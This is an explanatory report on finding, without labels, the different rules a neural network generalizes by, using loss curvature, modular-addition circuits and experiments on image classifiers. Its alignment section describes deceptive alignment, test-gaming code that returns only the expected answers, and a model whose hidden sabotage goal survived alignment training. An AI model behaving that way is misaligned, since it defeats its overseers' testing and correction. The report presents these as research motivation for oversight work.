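# Unsupervised discovery of the directions along which a neural network generalizes

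## How one trained network can generalize in several ways

A neural network generalizes when it gives sensible answers to inputs outside its training data. The training data rarely determine how it will do so, because several rules can fit the same examples equally well but disagree about a new one. A trained network may follow one of these rules or several at once. Unsupervised discovery of generalization directions is the attempt to find such rules inside a network, as directions in which one can shift its internal numbers, without labels that identify the rules. Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky posed the problem in this form in August 2023, during a summer research programme on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

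### What training does

A neural network calculates an output from input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as replacing every negative sum with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. A large network has billions of weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every input. A million weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a million-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the weights together, some up and some down, in fixed proportions. Directions in the space of activations are defined the same way.

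In a classifier, the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how bad those probabilities are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training examples, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 on that example, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. This pushes the network toward right answers on the training examples, regardless of how it computes them.

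### Two rules, one training set

A network trained to classify dog breeds may be able to use either the snout or the ears, since almost every photograph of a dog shows both. A network that uses the snout can therefore have the same loss on the whole training set as one that uses the ears. The two give different answers when the ears are out of frame, or when a crossbreed has one parent's snout and the other's ears. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences on new inputs to differences in the networks' internal algorithms and representations.

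In practice a network often learns some of both. Vaintrob's *Logits, log odds and loss for parallel circuits* gives the example of simple image classifiers that seem to assess an animal's nose and its ears in separate circuits, parts of the network that each do one identifiable job, and then add the logits. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds, which is the correct way to combine two independent and well-calibrated forecasts. If each circuit is right with odds of about 100 to 1, two together err roughly once in 10,000 cases and three roughly once in a million. So a second circuit is worth having even when the first is already right 99% of the time. Real circuits are seldom fully independent, and Vaintrob offers the calculation as a toy model, comparable to the ideal gas in physics.

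The way gradient descent searches may also lead a network to learn several solutions. Vaintrob and Rimsky argue in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* that training finds nearby, easy improvements and builds on them. Two circuits that each need ten weights set correctly are far easier to find, one after the other, than a single circuit that needs twenty set correctly at once. They predict that where a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will tend to find both, at least in part. Their experiments fit this only roughly, since circuits often formed in pairs or threes, which would be unlikely if training found them strictly one at a time.

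### When the rules are goals

Suppose a company trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The model could earn high ratings by following the rule "help the person" or the rule "produce whatever looks good to the person." Both rules score the same while raters can check the answers, but they lead to different answers once checking gets hard. For example, a programming assistant can fix a bug, or it can write code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists hard-coded answers to programming tasks as a form of cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and adds that the word "cheating" need not imply an intent to deceive.

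Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained for, rather than another goal that scored equally well in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defines it more narrowly, applying it only to networks that themselves search for actions that serve some internal objective. Its example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

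Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what the designers want. The model trained on ratings could have either problem. If bad answers get high ratings because they look good, the training goal is wrong, and a model that learns to produce good-looking answers is doing what it was trained to do. The inner problem occurs when the ratings are accurate on every training example but the model still learns the other rule.

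In deceptive alignment, a system has goals other than the training goal but behaves well in training because it models its overseers. According to Hubinger and colleagues, such a system optimizes for the training goal as a means to an end. The red-seeking agent fails visibly in the first maze with a blue door, whereas a deceptively aligned system could behave well on any input it recognises as a test.

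Additional ordinary testing does not help much with either problem. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, where the two rules agree, so a perfect score is equally good evidence for both. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs an input on which they differ, and she cannot construct one unless she already suspects what the other rule is. A model can also behave better in tests while keeping an unwanted disposition. In an experiment described by the news site The Decoder, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage and then put it through alignment training. The training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that assuring safety requires understanding the model's internal structure. They acknowledge the objections that such understanding may be unnecessary for alignment or impossible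 to achieve.

### Curvature as the shape of a valley

Much of the work on finding rules inside a network starts from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If a network had only two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground there. Gradient descent goes downhill and ends near the bottom of a valley. A step along the valley floor hardly changes the loss, while a step up the side raises it quickly.

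The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it describes this shape for any number of weights. Its eigenvectors are the natural axes of the valley, such as "along the floor" and "up the side". Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the ground curves in that direction. In symbols, for trained weights θ at a minimum of the loss L, with Hessian H and an eigenvector v of length one:

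L(θ + tv) ≈ L(θ) + ½λt², where Hv = λv

Here t is the step length and λ is the eigenvalue. A step of t = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when λ = 100 and by 0.00005 when λ = 0.01.

Trained classifiers have few steep directions. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, report that there are as many as there are classes, and that the steps of gradient descent are mostly along these directions. A classifier of ten breeds would then have about ten steep directions, however many weights it has, and moving in the vast number of other directions would hardly change the loss. The valley picture is somewhat misleading here, because *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) warns that two-dimensional intuitions about hills and valleys often fail in high dimensions, where the low ground can extend in many directions at once.

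The curvature of the loss also depends on the data used to compute it. A direction that damages the ear rule may be nearly flat for ordinary dog photographs, because the snout rule still classifies most of them correctly, but steep for photographs that show only ears. Vaintrob and Rimsky based their 2023 experiments on this contrast.

### Clock arithmetic, a task with several circuits

To check whether a method finds the right parts of a network, researchers need a network whose parts they already know. The standard choice is a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. In general, the network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a number p, usually a prime.

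In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30% of all pairs for p = 113. The network memorized its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but failed on most of the others for thousands more. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The network scored perfectly on the training pairs both before and after the jump, first by recall and later by a method that works for every pair.

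Nanda and colleagues worked out that method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle, adds the angles of a and b, and scores every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The frequency k is the whole number of times you go around the circle when counting from 0 to p. On an ordinary clock face, k = 1. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and this network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

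In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough. But some wrong answers score very close to the maximum, and these answers differ between frequencies. The table gives the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones.

| Frequency k | Correct answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 3.00 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

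At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well as the right one, but when the scores from all the frequencies are added, the right answer scores clearly higher than the others. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) find in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

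Each frequency has its own circuit. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer of Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. Which frequencies a network uses depends partly on chance. Four more runs from other random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between runs. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Vaintrob and Rimsky counted four to seven circuits per run at the largest prime they tried. A network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) used all 11 frequencies available for p = 23.

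These circuits are only partly redundant. Most of them fall well short alone, but they correct one another's errors. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues measured the overlap by ablation, which means disabling part of a network, on a 31-hour clock with 15 frequencies. Without its two strongest frequencies, the network still got 83% of unseen sums right. It got 23% right with only those two, and 97% with the strongest eight. Zhong, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a 59-hour clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), where one network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three.

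Zhong and colleagues also argued that networks of slightly different design add by two different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the same trained networks and found that both designs use one algorithm. Neither group disputes that the networks have separate circuits for separate frequencies, but the neurons those circuits occupy can vary. Sager and colleagues changed only how training distributes its corrections among neurons, and the same computation spread from the equivalent of 154 neurons to 254, in a layer of 256. A search for modules, the parts of a network that each carry out one way of generalizing, therefore cannot assume that each module has its own compact set of neurons, which is one reason to look for directions.

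Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes something similar in a full-sized language model. Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers on several circles in parallel, including circles for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August. The researchers had to enlarge these circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers through them, so they call their account incomplete.

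Modular addition has a major limitation as a test case, because its circuits all compute the same sum and differ only in which wrong answers they score almost as high as the correct one. A method that separates these circuits can separate modules, but it is less clear whether it could also find a second rule with a different aim, such as looking good instead of helping.

Can a method without labels find the different ways a network generalizes, as directions in its weights or activations? If so, what could people who oversee AI systems do with those directions that they cannot do now? Would removing the unwanted directions during training solve inner alignment?

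## What a generalization direction is

Researchers have used "generalization direction" and similar phrases for at least four things, two of which are nearly opposites. Three are directions in a network's weights, and one is a direction in its activations. This report calls them free, separating, shared and activation directions.

### Four definitions

A free direction is one in which the weights can move without harming performance. Vaintrob and Rimsky use the term this way at the start of *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, where they describe a common argument that simple solutions have many free directions and so fill a larger region of weight space. To find the free directions, you take the k eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues and keep every direction orthogonal to them. If those eigenvectors are the rows of a matrix V, a direction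 v is free when Vv = 0. You have to choose k, because most of the remaining eigenvalues are small but not exactly zero.

A separating direction keeps one module working and damages another. Vaintrob and Rimsky call this a generalization direction too, later in the same essay. Their recipe needs two data sets, one for the rule to keep and one for the rule to damage:

d = (I − VᵀV)u

Here the rows of V are the top Hessian eigenvectors on the first data set, u is a top eigenvector on the second, and I is the identity matrix. The formula removes the part of u that would disturb the rule we want to keep.

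Shared directions are those with the highest curvature averaged over many inputs, while free directions are those with low curvature. A high average suggests a mechanism that many inputs use. For example, a direction with a curvature of 10 on one memorized example and zero on 9,999 others has an average of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 0.5 on every example has an average 500 times as large. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for general skills in the shared directions to separate them from memorized text.

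The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so the method uses K-FAC to approximate the curvature of one weight matrix at a time. K-FAC needs two smaller matrices: A, the average of aaᵀ over the activations a that enter the weight matrix, and G, the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of the loss with respect to its outputs. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is a direction in that weight matrix with an estimated curvature of λμ. The method draws the labels for the loss from the model's own predictions, so it works on unlabelled data.

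An activation direction is a vector v that changes behaviour when someone adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer, turning h into h + αv. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the usual way to find one, which requires contrasting examples. For truthfulness, researchers average the activations on several true statements and subtract the average on similar false ones. The weights stay fixed, and the definition doesn't use the curvature of the loss.

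### A network with three weights

A simple example is a network with three weights, a, b and c, where each letter stands for that weight's distance from its trained value. The loss is 5a² on data that only rule A can solve, and 5b² on data that only rule B can solve. On the mixed task, where both rules help, the loss is 2(a² + b²). The network does not use c. The curvature of the mixed task's loss, which is its second derivative, is therefore 4 along a, 4 along b and 0 along c. The table shows what a step of length one does in each direction, and its last column classifies the direction by its effect on the mixed task.

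| Direction of the step | Rise in rule A's loss | Rise in rule B's loss | Rise in mixed loss | Kind of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 2 | Shared; separating (keeps B) |
| b | 0 | 5 | 2 | Shared; separating (keeps A) |
| Halfway between a and b | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Shared |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | Free |

On rule A's data alone, both b and c are free. With V = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0, 1, 0), the recipe for separating directions returns the b axis, which is one of these free directions. The separation is weaker when the rules overlap. If rule B depended equally on a and b, with a loss of 5((a + b)/√2)², the recipe would still return the b axis, but a unit step would raise rule B's loss by 2.5 instead of 5. If both rules depended on a alone, the subtraction would leave nothing, so no separating direction would exist.

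In Vaintrob and Rimsky's image classifier, the mixed loss rose along separating directions, with a curvature comparable to the ten or so largest eigenvalues. They had at first expected to find separating directions that were also free, because disabling one of two redundant rules would not raise the loss. They explain the rise with a toy calculation. Suppose each rule gives the correct answer with certainty on 90% of images and assigns equal probability to ten labels on the rest. Its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the hard images for the two rules are independent, both rules fail on only 1% of images, and a network with both has a loss of about 0.023. Disabling one rule therefore makes the loss ten times as large, even though accuracy falls only from about 99% to 91%.

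The example also shows that the mixed task alone is enough to find the plane containing a and b, but not to separate the two rules within it. The curvature is 4 along a, along b and along every mixture of the two, so a program that computes eigenvectors can return any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. It could return the direction halfway between a and b, which damages both rules equally.

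Vaintrob and Rimsky report that the separating directions look much like any others close to the minimum, but farther out each follows a "sloped canyon", a strip of lower loss that descends to the minimum. Adding a term a²b² to the mixed loss reproduces this pattern. The Hessian at the minimum stays the same, and a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02 in every direction in the plane. A step of 3 raises it by 18 along either axis but by about 38 halfway between them. A search that uses more than the Hessian could therefore find the axes without labels.

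### Changing the units

Suppose someone records b in units ten times smaller, so that b′ = 10b. The mixed loss becomes 2a² + 0.02b′², and the curvature along this axis falls from 4 to 0.04. The network hasn't changed, but a now looks like the only shared direction, and a researcher who keeps just the top eigenvector will classify b′ as free.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised the best-known form of this objection, against the claim that networks in flatter valleys generalize better. Many networks use rectified units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero and leave positive ones alone. If you multiply all the weights entering a layer of such units by 10 and divide all the weights leaving it by 10, every output stays the same. But the curvature with respect to the incoming weights falls by a factor of 100, and the curvature with respect to the outgoing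 weights rises by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for a network with one such layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is as large as you like.

This rescaling differs slightly from a change of units. A change of units describes the same network in new coordinates, while the rescaling moves to a different point in the same coordinates that computes the same function. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, solve the problem for changes of units and leave rescaling to others. They keep track of the metric, a matrix G that defines lengths in weight space, and use the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H in place of those of H. In the example, G starts as the identity. After the change of units, a step of one in b′ is a step of 0.1 in the original units,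 so the entry of G for b′ becomes 0.01. Dividing the entry of H, 0.04, by 0.01 gives 4 again.

This makes the answer consistent but leaves open which metric to start with. Two researchers who use different units and each assume the identity metric will still disagree. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the training method implies a metric. Ordinary gradient descent treats all weights alike, whereas the popular method Adam rescales each weight's steps according to the size of its past gradients. When they measured curvature with the metric each method implies, Adam ended in much sharper minima than gradient descent. The training method's metric is a reasonable default, but it is not guaranteed to match the network's rules.

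Another reply is that the objection would rule out too much. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that the rescaling also changes the gradient, not just the Hessian, so the argument would count equally against training networks by gradient descent, which plainly works. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) give this reply some support in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. They rescaled networks and continued training, and the flatness quickly returned to a typical value. In practice, training does not leave a network at an arbitrary point among the rescaled versions that compute the same function. That makes curvature measurements more repeatable, but it is not evidence that the eigenvectors match anything the network has learned.

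To account for rescaling, some measures multiply each layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, this cancels a rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons. They propose using the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a given function. This probability is the same for all equivalent networks, but it describes the function as a whole and gives no directions.

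A more thorough approach is to treat all equivalent networks as a single point and measure curvature in the resulting smaller space, called a quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that gradients and Hessians should be defined on the quotient. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves that, under certain assumptions, flatness in the quotient implies that the network's output changes smoothly with its input, and that this smoothness limits the network's error on new data. In a test on a ten-neuron network, the predicted limit on quotient curvature held for all 11 training settings that met the theorem's stability condition. Directions in the quotient cannot be artefacts of rescaling, but Miyagawa still has to choose a metric on the quotient, so the measured curvature still depends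 on a choice of units.

Separating directions, unlike the others, can be measured in a way that does not depend on the choice of units. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians of the loss on the two rules' data. The ratio of vᵀH_Bv to vᵀH_Av compares how much a step along v raises the loss on rule B's data with how much it raises the loss on rule A's. In the three-weight example, a step along the b axis raises the loss for rule B and leaves the loss for rule A unchanged, whether the curvature for rule B is 10 or 0.1. But calculating the ratio requires separate data for each rule, which an unsupervised method does not have.

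### Flat directions that come from the architecture

Most of the free directions in a network may have nothing to do with what it learned. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, begin with a network that has no rectified units, so that two successive layers simply multiply the input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, such a network has 460 weights. M has 400 entries, and each one gives an exactly flat direction, so only 60 directions are curved. (Swapping two hidden units also preserves the output, but it is a jump rather than a gradual change, so it adds no flat direction.)

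Kühn and Rosenow then introduced the rectified units gradually, by increasing a strength ε from 0 to 1. Twenty of the 400 eigenvalues, which correspond to rescalings of the kind Dinh and colleagues used, stayed at exactly zero. Nearly all the others rose in proportion to ε² but remained small, and their eigenvectors stayed close to the original flat directions.

They found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table breaks down the network's 410,880 weight directions, which they derived from a version without rectified units.

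| Type of direction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Curved | 900 | 0.2% |
| Flat because of the architecture | 383,232 | 93.3% |
| Flat because the images hardly vary in that respect | 26,748 | 6.5% |

The 900 steepest directions of the real network closely matched the 900 predicted ones, apart from nine outliers. Kühn and Rosenow got such a sharp boundary by first rescaling the images so that 100 combinations of pixels, which carry 90% of the variation, dominated the rest. Without the rescaling, the boundary blurs and the choice of k becomes harder to justify.

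The 383,232 architectural directions follow from the sizes of the layers, so an untrained network of the same shape has them too. Moving along them hardly changes the output for any image. The other 26,748 are more relevant to generalization, because moving along them changes the output only for images that vary in ways the training images hardly do. Both groups have nearly the same curvature under the Hessian, so a list of free directions mixes the two.

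### What the curved directions count

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, argue that the number of curved directions equals the number of independent features in the network. Their argument assumes a network f that fits its training data perfectly. The Hessian entry for weights j and k is then

H_jk = ℓ″ Σₓ (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k)

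where the sum runs over the training inputs x and ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. They illustrate it with f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x. Its derivatives with respect to the three weights are 1, x and cos x, which they call the network's features. Each entry of the Hessian is then the sum, over the data, of the product of two features. Two features are orthogonal if that sum is zero. The eigenvectors are combinations of features that are all orthogonal to one another, and an eigenvalue of zero means that the network has fewer independent features than weights. If the third feature were 2x instead of cos x, for example, raising θ₁ by 2 and lowering θ₂ by 1 would change nothing.

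The count also depends on which inputs are in the data. If the training set for the original function contains only x = 0 and x = 1, one direction must be flat, because two points are too few to distinguish three features. Raising θ₀ by 1 and lowering θ₁ by 0.46 and θ₂ by 1 leaves the outputs at 0 and 1 unchanged but raises the output at x = 3 by 0.61. Like the 26,748 directions in the CIFAR-10 network, this direction changes how the network generalizes without changing its training loss.

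Commenters on the essay raised two objections. The first was that the formula treats the output as a single number, while most networks have several outputs, which makes the curvature of the loss a matrix inside the sum. The commenter later agreed that this matters less than it first seemed. The second objection, which is harder to answer, concerned the word "feature". The derivatives in the example are recognizable functions such as cos x because the output is linear in the weights, but in a deep network they depend on the weights of every layer. Bushnaq replied that a deep network behaves like one big linear layer for very small changes, and called the result a suggestive hint rather than a derivation of the right definition. The count is therefore best understood as the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs on the training data. These ways need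 not correspond to concepts that a person would recognize.

The number of curved directions can also differ from the number of rules a network has learned. The three-weight network has two of each only because each rule uses a single weight. Vaintrob and Rimsky set up their image classifier so that each of its two rules would take up roughly a hundred directions. The CIFAR-10 network has 900 curved directions because it has 100 effective input dimensions multiplied by nine effective output dimensions, and it would have 900 whether it recognized a dog by one rule or by five.

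### Concepts that lie on curves

A different problem with activation directions is that they are straight, and Goodfire gives evidence in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that many concepts lie along curves in activation space. Language models, for example, arrange the months in a loop. No single direction always leads to later months, because the way forward from January is roughly opposite to the way forward from July. A straight path from January to July passes near the centre of the loop, which doesn't represent any month.

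Goodfire's researchers studied a small model that predicts the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers fitted this curve and moved the activations along it, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activations in a straight line between those for two car positions, the predicted images became garbled along the way. Some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding position.

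Methods that divide activations into many separate directions can also hide a curve. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation vector into a few directions from a large set, without using labeled data. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder represented this curve with 23 directions, and none of their automatically generated labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", mentioned rhyme.

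Goodfire also calls the straight-line picture surprisingly powerful, and it may be good enough for turning a rule off. A researcher who wants to disable the ear rule in a dog classifier only needs the network to work at the end of the line, whereas the position of a car has to make sense at every point along it. A more immediate limitation for rules in the weights is that one direction is rarely a whole rule. If a rule takes up about a hundred directions, as in Vaintrob and Rimsky's classifier, a step along one of them may damage only part of it, so a researcher should look for the subspace that contains them all.

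## Separating two generalizations with the Hessian

In the summer of 2023, Vaintrob and Rimsky tried to find such subspaces in a network they had built to contain two rules. They first gave their method examples of both rules, then of only one, and finally of neither.

### Images with two clues

Each training image was the average of a handwritten digit and a pattern with the same label. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images. The patterns were random 6×6 grids of on and off cells, enlarged to 28×28, each with a randomly chosen label from 0 to 9. The network could find an image's label by recognizing the digit or by memorizing the pattern's label. Recognizing digits also works on new handwriting, but the network can't work out the label of a new pattern because the labels are arbitrary.

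Vaintrob and Rimsky trained a small convolutional network on the averaged images alone. It reached about 95% accuracy on them, and over 50% on pure digits and on pure patterns, where guessing would give 10%, so it had partly learned both rules. The scores on the pure images may understate how much it had learned, because the network had trained only on digits at half strength with a pattern on top.

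For the main experiments, Vaintrob and Rimsky used a different version of the network, which they trained further on the pure digits and pure patterns to get a cleaner signal from each rule. This version scored well on all three kinds of image. They report from some quick observations that the network trained only on the mix behaved similarly. However, training on separate datasets may itself encourage separate modules, so the results are better evidence about rules that researchers put into a network than about rules that a network learns on its own.

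### Steering when both rules are known

The idea of looking for separate modules came partly from networks that Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark had trained with a penalty that favours sparse, modular weights. In those networks each rule had its own neurons, the rules voted on the answer, and setting one group of neurons to zero removed one rule. Ordinary networks rarely divide so neatly, because one neuron often takes part in several computations. Vaintrob and Rimsky therefore looked for separate subspaces of weight space, and changed the weights by

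Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v

This adds a step size t to the recipe for a separating direction. Δθ is the change in the weights, V again holds the top eigenvectors for the rule being kept, and v is a unit-length top eigenvector for the rule being damaged.

The three-weight network shows what happens when the rules overlap. Rule A still has the loss 5a², but suppose rule B now uses both a and b, with a loss of 5(0.6a + 0.8b)². To keep A and damage B, we set V = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0):

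VᵀVv = (0.6, 0, 0)

(I − VᵀV)v = (0, 0.8, 0)

Δθ = (0, 0.8t, 0)

Rule A's loss doesn't change, since the step doesn't change a. Rule B's loss rises by 5(0.8 × 0.8t)² = 2.048t². Without the projection, a step of t along v would have raised rule B's loss by 5t², but it would also have raised rule A's by 1.8t². Protecting rule A reduces the damage to rule B by about 59%. A larger step can make up for this, as long as the quadratic formula still holds at that distance. With t = 1.56, the projected step raises rule B's loss as much as an unprojected step with t = 1.

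In general, if the part of v that lies in the span of the kept rule's directions has length c, the projection multiplies the damage by (1 − c²)². This leaves 41% of the damage when c is 0.6 and less than 4% when c is 0.9. So the method works well only if the two modules mostly use different directions.

The two rules apparently did separate in the image classifier. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* reports that the loss hardly rose on the kept rule's data but rose a great deal on the damaged rule's data, whichever rule was kept. The loss on the mixed images also rose, but only to about a tenth of the loss on the damaged rule's data.

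Their toy calculation, in which each rule guesses on 10% of images, also accounts for this gap. The last column of the table extends the calculation to a network that has lost rule B completely and guesses whenever an image contains only B's clue.

| Test images | Loss with both rules | Loss without rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's clue | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Only B's clue | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| Both clues | 0.023 | 0.23 |

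Without rule B, the mixed loss is still only a tenth of the loss on images with only B's clue. The rise in the mixed loss from 0.023 to 0.23 depends on the rules failing independently. If half the images that are hard for A were also hard for B, the two would fail together on 5% of images, the mixed loss would start at 0.115, and losing B would only double it. Independence is a reasonable assumption in this experiment because only the label connected a digit with its pattern. It might not hold for photographs of dogs, where blur could hide the snout and the ears at once.

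Vaintrob makes the same point more generally in a comment on *Logits, log odds and loss for parallel circuits*. If only one circuit handles any given input, removing a circuit subtracts the inputs it handled from the score. If several circuits combine their predictions on the same input, removing one multiplies the error.

### How clean the separation was

Vaintrob and Rimsky also concluded that the two modules were independent, at least in their most important directions. They therefore argued that the damage was "mechanistically clean", meaning that it should affect all parts of the unwanted rule by comparable amounts on average and leave no hidden remnant that behaves strangely on unusual inputs. They believed theirs was the first ready-made method for disabling a module, since earlier researchers had to interpret a network piece by piece to find the parts to remove.

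The two rules might not have been independent, because they use the same ten outputs. Fort and Ganguli found that the gradients of a given class score point in similar directions for very different images, so one might expect the rules to share some of their steepest directions.

The claim that no remnant survives has less support. The published results are losses and accuracies on digits, patterns and mixtures of the two. A network can fail on all the pure digits and still contain most of what it used to read them, especially if the rule takes up about a hundred directions and the step moves along only one of them. One could check by briefly retraining the damaged network on digits and comparing it with a network that had never learned them. If the damaged network learned the digits much faster, part of the rule must have survived.

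### When only one rule is known

People who oversee an AI system may have examples of the behaviour they want, but none of the behaviour they should worry about. Vaintrob and Rimsky call the corresponding problem semi-supervised. In their test, they had the mixed images and the pure patterns, and tried to find the module that reads digits.

In the original three-weight network, where rule B depends on b alone, knowing one rule is enough to find the other. The mixed loss is 2(a² + b²), and a program might return (0.6, 0.8, 0) as an eigenvector of its Hessian. Moving in that direction damages both rules. But if we know that rule A uses a, the projection sets the first entry to zero and leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which lies along rule B's axis. This works only when there are two rules, because with a third, the remainder could be any mixture of the two unknown ones.

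Vaintrob and Rimsky reached the digit rule without this shortcut, by disabling the pattern rule with a simplified version of the sphere search, their method for when no rules are known. They reported that this worked reasonably well, though not as well as having examples of both rules. They showed the result in a plot and left the details for a later post.

### Why the eigenvectors of the mixed task are not enough

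When neither rule is known, only the mixed loss is available. In the three-weight network its Hessian is

H = diag(4, 4, 0)

Because the first two eigenvalues are equal, a program can return mixtures such as (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) instead of the two axes. More numerical precision would not help, because the matrix contains no information about where the axes are.

Unequal eigenvalues help less than one might hope. Suppose the curvature is 4 along a and 3.8 along b. The eigenvectors are then exactly the two axes, provided that a and b do not interact. Now add a small interaction of 0.1, so that the part of the Hessian for a and b becomes

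| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 0.1 |
| **b** | 0.1 | 3.8 |

The eigenvectors are at an angle φ to the axes, where tan 2φ = 2 × 0.1 / (4 − 3.8) = 1, so φ is 22.5 degrees. A unit step along the steeper eigenvector raises rule A's loss by 4.27 and rule B's by 0.73. An interaction only 2.5% as large as the curvature therefore mixes the rules noticeably. If the two curvatures were equal, any interaction would turn the eigenvectors by 45 degrees, and a step along either one would damage both rules equally.

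Classifiers probably have interactions of this kind. In Fort and Ganguli's model of the Hessian, the steep directions come from the average gradients of the class scores. If a network computes its score for "seven" by adding a digit score and a pattern score, the gradient of that score is the sum of the two gradients. The steep direction for "seven" would then lie between the directions for the two rules, and the same would be true for the other nine classes. This fits Vaintrob and Rimsky's observation that the directions separating their rules did not appear to be eigenvectors of the mixed Hessian.

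Equal or nearly equal eigenvalues are also common outside toy examples. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) traces them to hidden symmetry. It shows that a trained three-layer network that sorts points into k classes can lie close to a reference network whose Hessian is highly symmetric. In the reference network, k − 1 directions share the same eigenvalue. The trained network breaks this symmetry, which splits the shared eigenvalue into k − 1 separate ones, or 14 in the example with 15 classes. A network trained on MNIST shows the same organization once the calculation accounts for the geometry of its weight space.

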